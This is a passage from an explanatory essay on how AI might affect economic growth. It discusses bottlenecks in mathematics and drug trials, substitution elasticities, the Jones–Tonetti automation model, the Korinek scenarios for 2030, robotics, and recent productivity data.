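Any acceleration may also fade. If φ is 0 and the budget stays constant, the outcome's growth rate is inversely proportional to its level. If AI made growth 2.25 times as fast, growth would return to its original rate by the time the outcome had risen 2.25-fold, though the outcome would still be higher than without AI. Jones reports evidence that progress gets harder in this sense, both for computer chips and for the economy as a whole.

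### Mathematics, where thinking is nearly everything

Pure mathematics doesn't depend on experiments or observations, and other mathematicians or a computer can check a proof. Jones therefore gives it as an example of a field in which a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously. In 2026, AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture and solved one of the Millennium Problems, which fits that expectation well.

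Mathematics also shows why machines' share of spending can be a misleading guide to their future effect. Suppose machines account for only 5% of a mathematics department's spending. The elasticity of progress with respect to machine intelligence is then 0.05, and infinitely good machines would speed up the department by 11% if they kept to their current tasks. If they also took over 90% of the mathematicians' work, progress would be 111 times as fast. An elasticity measured before AI could write proofs would have made smarter machines seem unimportant to mathematics, because it reflected only the tasks machines did at the time.

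We can't tell from a few famous problems how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving. These problems are unusually good targets for AI, because each has a precise statement and a clear test of success. Somebody still has to decide which new questions are worth asking, and people have to understand an answer before they can build on it. If mathematicians insist on doing both themselves, that work will limit how fast the field moves. The economic value is also uncertain, since a theorem raises output only when someone in another field uses it, and that field may move much more slowly.

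Most other sciences lie between mathematics and medicine, and researchers could measure where. Jones points to PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine learning papers. Its designers split the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and by 2025 the best system managed 21% of them. This gives a rough automation share for one kind of research done entirely on computers. A similar test for a biology laboratory would have to include bench work. Jones also points out that a high average score could mislead if a single mistake can ruin the whole project, as in Kremer's O-ring model.

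### Drug development, where people have to be the test

The AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for decades, and its creators won a Nobel Prize. A drug developer who knows a protein's shape still has to find a compound that acts on it without harming the patient, and then test the compound in cells, animals and people. Jones expects AlphaFold to help with this but not to speed up cancer drug discovery tenfold.

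As of October 2026, the American regulator, the FDA, had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The tracker also lists the FDA's typical figures for each stage of testing:

| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% |
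| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| 3 | Is it better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplied together, these rates mean that only about 6% of the drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. AI could therefore add a great deal by picking better drugs, but how much depends on which phase improves. If every drug passed phase 1 and the later rates stayed the same, about 9% would pass all three. Doubling the phase 2 success rate instead would raise the figure to about 13%.

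The evidence so far is mostly about phase 1. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better there than traditional ones, but that the advantage might not last in later trials, and that few AI-discovered drugs have reached trials at all. Phase 1 results would be likely to improve first, because a molecule's safety depends largely on its chemistry, and developers have a lot of data on that. Phase 2 tests whether developers were right about the cause of the disease, and for many diseases the relevant data don't exist. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug didn't get past an early trial.

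The AI drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, Takeda's once-daily pill for psoriasis. Its phase 3 trials covered nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). The trials met all 44 of their ranked secondary goals, which included completely clear skin, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*. The drug then beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The FDA began its review in September 2026 and should decide by mid-March, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

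People disagree about how much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics simulations, and there is no agreed definition of an "AI-discovered" drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Another drug, Sotyktu, blocks the same enzyme, TYK2, and has been on the American market since 2022, so doctors already knew by the time of Takeda's phase 3 trials that this way of treating psoriasis worked. Zasocitinib's success is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, but much weaker evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease.

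Trials also limit how much time AI can save. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to figures Bilodeau cites. At the upper end of the FDA's ranges, the three trial phases take about six and a half years, and the review of zasocitinib will add about six months. If AI finished everything before the trials in an afternoon, a 15-year project would still take about seven years. Companies could test many more drugs at once, but each would need its own money, doctors and patients.

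Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does anything. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 requires 400 people per group, 0.4 requires 100, and 0.8 requires 25. If smarter AI finds drugs that work much better, trials will need fewer people even under current rules. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. Unlike in most trials, so many people were catching the disease that a difference between the groups soon showed up.

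A powerful drug still needs a large trial to show that it is safe. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If harm appears only after two years, they have to wait that long to see it. Amodei hopes AI will help find a drug against aging, but the benefit of such a drug might take decades to measure.

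His answer is that AI could develop cell cultures, animal models or simulations that predict a drug's effects in people much better, so that fewer candidates fail and some trials become unnecessary. This may be the most valuable thing a very intelligent system could do for medicine, because it would ease the bottleneck itself. But researchers can check whether a simulation predicts side effects only by comparing its predictions with what happened to people. They could use decades of trial records for common drug types, while a new kind of treatment has no such records until the first patients have tried it.

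## The whole economy: how scarce inputs limit growth

Clinical trials, unwritten know-how and human reviewers each limit what smarter AI can do in a particular field. A national economy has all of these bottlenecks, but it can get around some of them by moving workers and money to where they are most needed. Economists therefore need a model of how the parts of the economy interact to estimate how smarter AI would affect growth. Computers, which have improved exponentially for half a century, provide a precedent.

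### What computers did for growth

Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Kording and Marinescu cite estimates that information technology added at most one percentage point a year to growth, even in the 1990s and 2000s, when its effect was greatest. One extra point a year for 20 years makes an economy 22% bigger, which is a lot for one technology. But if the cost of computing halves every two years, a dollar buys about a thousand times as much computing after 20 years. The elasticity of output with respect to computing per dollar was therefore at most about 0.03.

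American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with no lasting acceleration from electricity, engines or computers. Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. If so, growth would have slowed without computers, and comparing growth before and after they arrived understates what they added.

Spending on computers also provides evidence about σ. If the price of computing halves and σ is 0.5, firms buy about 1.4 times as much of it and spend about 30% less. If σ is 2, they buy four times as much and spend twice as much. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0%. The long decline suggests that computing is a poor substitute for other inputs. But the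 share also rises when computers take on new tasks, which may have happened in the 1990s, and the figures stop before most of the AI data center boom.

### If software were free

In a talk also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones said that infinite software would make us about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of GDP.

To see why, let Z be the amount of software, X the amount of everything else, and s software's share of spending. If we measure both amounts relative to today and σ is 0.5, output Y is

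1/Y = s/Z + (1 − s)/X

Today Z and X are both 1, so output Y is 1. If software becomes unlimited, the term s/Z disappears and output is X/(1 − s). If the amount of everything else stays the same, X is still 1 and output is 1/(1 − s). With s at 2%, that is 1/0.98, or about 1.02.

But if software is free, nobody needs to spend 2% of GDP on making it, and the programmers can take other jobs. The share of the economy's resources going to everything else rises from 1 − s to 1, so X rises to 1/(1 − s). Output is then 1/(1 − s)², or about 1.04. Half of this gain comes from unlimited software and half from having more of everything else. For other values of σ, output is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) if the other inputs are fixed, and to the power 1/(1 − σ) if the freed resources can move.

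This table gives output as a multiple of today's:

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | σ = 0.3, other inputs fixed | σ = 0.3, freed resources move | σ = 0.5, other inputs fixed | σ = 0.5, freed resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

The choice of assumption hardly matters for software, but it matters much more for all work that can be done remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, they calculate that output would rise by less than a fifth if AI did this work infinitely well. That calculation holds the other inputs fixed, so it implies that the office workers who used to earn a third of national income would produce nothing afterwards. If they all found equally productive work elsewhere,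 output would rise by 78%. The actual increase would probably fall between these two figures, and be closer to the lower one at first, because an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician.

The 2% is also only software's share today. Once software is free, people will use it for tasks that they now do by hand, just as websites replaced much of the work of travel agents. The example is good evidence that better software adds little if people use it only for its current tasks, but we can't infer from it how many new tasks people would use free software for.

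### When half the economy is intelligence

In Kording and Marinescu's model of a physical and an intelligence sector, σ is 0.6, so returns to intelligence saturate. That is the middle of the range Oberfield and Raval estimated for capital and labor in American manufacturing. Kording and Marinescu use it because they think capital resembles the physical input and labor the intelligence input. In a simulation with σ at 1.33, returns don't saturate, and wages keep growing as long as AI does.

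The ceiling depends on the weight of the physical sector as well as on σ. Kording and Marinescu use a weight of 0.2, which they chose to illustrate a pattern in wages rather than from data. With that weight, if both sectors start at the same level and the physical sector stays fixed, unlimited intelligence multiplies output by about 11. With a weight of 0.5, it would multiply output by only 2.8. At 2% a year, the economy would take about 120 years to grow elevenfold. So even if returns to intelligence saturate, AI could transform the economy long before they do.

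Output and wages can also move in different directions. As AI takes over intelligence tasks in this model, people crowd into physical work. Wages rise at first because AI makes the whole economy more productive, but they later fall in the baseline simulation. If the two sectors substitute for each other more easily, output rises by more, but wages end up lower when automation is nearly complete. A government that wanted to protect wages could encourage investment in physical capital, which makes people in physical jobs more productive.

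### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti divide the economy into tasks that are all necessary, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. Firms can use people or machines for each task, and they switch to machines when machines become cheaper. The two options cost the same at the moment of the switch, so firms gain only afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than people do.

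Productivity growth (TFP) in their model is therefore

baseline growth + machines' share of income × machines' lead

where machines' lead is how much faster they improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For American private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of −0.1% a year, an income share of 35% and a lead of 3.6 percentage points. Together these give the actual growth rate of about 1.2%.

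They then imagine that firms stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950 but that machines kept improving at the same rate. By 2023, machines would have become about 14 times better relative to people, but only at the tasks machines had already been doing by 1950. Those tasks would have become so cheap that machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvement would then have added almost nothing, and TFP would have grown by about 0.2% a year, a loss of 87% of its growth.

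This supports the idea that smarter AI adds value mainly by taking on new tasks. But the figure of 87% is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks were automated in each decade, and they call this their "heroic measurement". The tool estimated that the automated share of tasks was about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, machines' lead almost disappears and the method gives no usable answer. The loss also depends on σ, and is 57% if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5. A loss above 100% means productivity would have fallen for 73 years while machines kept improving, which is hard to believe.

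The estimate has also changed between drafts. At a seminar in February, Jones and Tonetti attributed around half of past growth to automation (Balsinde 2026, *Past Automation and Future AI*). The 87% comes from their March 2026 draft, where they warn that the numbers may change again. Freezing automation in 1987 would have reduced TFP growth by 20% in the computer industry and by 50% in retail and software.

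### Slow growth or an explosion

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to project future growth, adding a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. In their first projection, AI continues the historical pattern, so machines' lead stays at 3.6 points. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

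In the second projection, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. In a later version, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to investor Peter McCluskey's blog, Bayesian Investor. Infinite income is impossible, but the model produces it because it leaves out land, energy and other things that would become scarce. The second projection also starts with growth of 4.2%, well above actual US growth, so the economy isn't on this path yet.

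The slow projection is close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti use a number, Φ, to measure how strongly new ideas lead to further ideas. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. Φ is about 2.06 in the fast projection and 0.95 in the slow one, so an increase of just over 5% would push the slow projection over the threshold, though the acceleration would still take generations. In the slow projection, it makes no visible difference for the next 75 years whether people always keep 3% of the tasks or machines take over all of them.

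### Scenarios for 2030

Most firms and governments plan for the next few years rather than the next 75. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, describes three ways the American economy could change by 2030, without estimating how likely each one is.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
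| Share of work tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, relative to no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

For small changes, the gain in TFP is roughly labor's share of income times the first three rows, with the productivity gain in logarithms. In the substantial scenario this is

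0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3.2%

GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes investment more profitable, so firms build up more capital. The size of the GDP gain depends heavily on how fast they can do so. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 21% if capital is hard to expand and by 43% if it is very easy. Almost all the extra income in that scenario goes to the owners of capital, and unemployment reaches 11.9%.

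Better performance on each task accounts for only part of the difference between the scenarios. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, the share of tasks AI can affect rises 2.5-fold, the use of AI on those tasks triples, and the productivity gain (in logarithms) rises 2.7-fold. A forecast of rapid AI progress but slow adoption could therefore be close to the modest scenario, which is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate.

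Each scenario also has a ceiling, because Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5. In the extreme scenario, AI does work that accounts for 18% of all spending, and it more than doubles productivity there. If AI kept to the same work but made it five times as productive, TFP would rise by about 23% instead of 13%. Infinitely good AI would raise it by 49%. (These figures are calculated here from the paper's price formula and leave out AI's effect on research.)

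Korinek and colleagues put AI's effect on innovation at well below 1% of output by 2030. They call this estimate a likely lower bound because the scenarios leave out progress in robotics and most of the ways AI could speed up its own development.

None of the three models uses a value of σ measured for AI. Jones and Tonetti, like Kording and Marinescu, start from estimates for capital and labor. They treat these estimates as an upper bound because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks. Korinek and colleagues use a commonly assumed value that goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates are above 1, and a value that high would remove the ceiling.

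### Aiming at the bottlenecks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago and contains nothing specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve every task in a fixed pattern, but real companies have a strong reason to aim their research at whatever limits production. If electricians are scarce and everything else is cheap, whoever invents a robot electrician will make a fortune.

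That criticism of the model is fair, but it weakens the forecast less. Companies had the same incentive throughout the 20th century, when wages were their largest cost, and Jones and Tonetti calibrated the model to what those companies achieved. Growth will be faster than in the slow projection only if AI makes companies better at removing bottlenecks than they used to be. Coey thinks it might, because AI could help scientists combine earlier work and choose more promising experiments. Since Φ is already so close to 1, even a small improvement could have a large effect in the long run.

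Coey also objects that in this model a better machine never helps a person do a task, because people and machines can only replace each other. But an electrician who can show an AI system a photograph of an old fuse box may finish the job sooner, which would ease a bottleneck without automating it.

Another objection is that the model lumps all ideas together, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. If better AI designs even better AI, intelligence could rise much faster than other technology. But if σ is below 1 and AI keeps doing the same tasks, this would bring the economy to its ceiling sooner without removing the ceiling. Self-improvement would make a lasting difference if the resulting AI could do new kinds of work, for example by designing robots cheap enough to replace people in physical jobs.

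### Robots

McCluskey thinks this will happen soon. He expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building, or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires. He believes robots' software can already learn about as well as people can, and the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

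McCluskey points out that if he is right about robots, Jones and Tonetti's own model predicts explosive growth. He disagrees with them mainly about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks. He adds that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what general-purpose AI can do.

However, his main evidence is that AI has rapidly improved at cognitive tasks, and he assumes that physical tasks will follow. Kording and Marinescu report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is slowing. The price of a given level of AI has been falling about fivefold every year, while rob
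prices took 30 years to fall that much. Charles Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a famous robot car race in 2005. A robot that works well in a laboratory in 2030 would still have to go into mass production before it could affect national output.

### Growth from copying

An economy can also grow by making more copies of an AI that never gets any smarter. On Noahpinion, Noah Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city. Coey similarly proposes adding "digital workers" to the growth model as labor that grows through investment instead of births.

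Suppose an AI worker, including its chips and robot body, costs $100,000 and produces goods worth $50,000 a year, and that a fifth of these workers wear out each year. If their owners spend 60% of what the workers produce on building more of them, new workers add 30% to the stock each year and wear removes 20%. The stock and its output therefore both grow by 10% a year until other inputs run short. A smarter model that doubled each worker's output would raise growth to 40%, and so would halving the cost of a worker.

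But if the owners reinvested only 20%, the share of GDP that Jones and Tonetti assume goes to investment, the stock of AI workers would shrink. At ordinary rates of investment, copying alone could speed up growth only if AI workers were considerably cheaper or more productive than this.

The example also assumes that AI workers can do everything the economy needs. If they do only office work, adding copies has the same effect as raising I in Kording and Marinescu's formula, and output still approaches a ceiling when σ is below 1. Smith accepts that physical tasks need physical machines. He expects something like another industrial revolution, with each person directing many machines, rather than an explosion in output. This could make people much richer even if Chollet is right that AI will never be much smarter than people.

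### Slow adoption

AI's effect on growth may be small so far because firms have barely begun to use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, similarly blames governance and other frictions for how little the world has changed.

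History fits this explanation well. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, according to Charles Jones. He expects AI to change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and stresses that a change can be enormous even if it takes 30 years instead of five.

Saturation and slow adoption lead to different predictions. If returns have saturated, a firm that already uses AI everywhere would gain little from a smarter model. If slow adoption is the problem, output could keep rising for years as more firms learned to use today's models, even if AI stopped improving.

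Slow adoption can easily be mistaken for saturation. Kording and Marinescu cite a 2025 report in which only 5% of firms had successfully introduced AI tools built for their own needs, and suggest this may indicate saturation. But a firm that can't get a tool to work has learned very little about how useful it would be if it did. They also cite a survey from late 2024 in which people who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their working time, which came to 1.4% across all workers. The second figure is lower only because most workers weren't using AI.

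The two explanations can also overlap. A smarter system may be easier to adopt because it can use a company's messy records without much help. But some delays may never end. For example, if the law always requires a doctor's signature, the doctor's time will remain a bottleneck.

### The latest figures

American productivity growth has roughly returned to normal after a weak decade. Output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and an average of 2.2% since 1947. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't explain the early part of it.

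Manufacturing output per hour, by contrast, has grown by only 0.3% a year since late 2019, and fell by 0.1% in the latest year. AI is probably not the reason for the difference, although we would expect such a gap if AI sped up office work while physical production held back the rest of the economy. Manufacturing productivity was already growing by just 0.1% a year in the previous business cycle.

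More people are using AI, but it is hard to tell from surveys how much of their work it does. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau figures from late 2025 showing that 18% of American firms used AI. By December 2026 the share was about a quarter, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. A firm counts as a user whether it uses AI for all its bookkeeping or one employee occasionally uses it to edit an email. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

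Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. By their formula, the total effect on TFP so far would be only about 0.3%, even if AI makes people about 40% more productive when they use it. Productivity statistics aren't precise enough to detect an effect this small. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate of that quarter's productivity growth, an annual rate of 3.6%. The estimate was later revised to 4.9%, which raised the estimated level of productivity by about 0.3%, as much as AI may have contributed in total so far.

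Korinek and colleagues say the weak effects of AI on jobs so far could mean that the economy is in the modest scenario or at the very beginning of a more extreme one. Nearly all the differences between their scenarios appear after 2027, so by 2030 it should at least be clear whether growth has reached anything like 15%.

A small effect in 2030 would still be ambiguous, because national figures combine how widely people use AI with how much it helps them. Suppose AI can affect 20% of tasks. In one country, people use it for a fifth of that work and become 35% more productive at it. In another, they use it for only 6% of that work but become 3.3 times as productive. TFP rises by about 0.7% in both. If people then used AI for all of that work, the total gain would be about 3% in the first country and 12% in the second.
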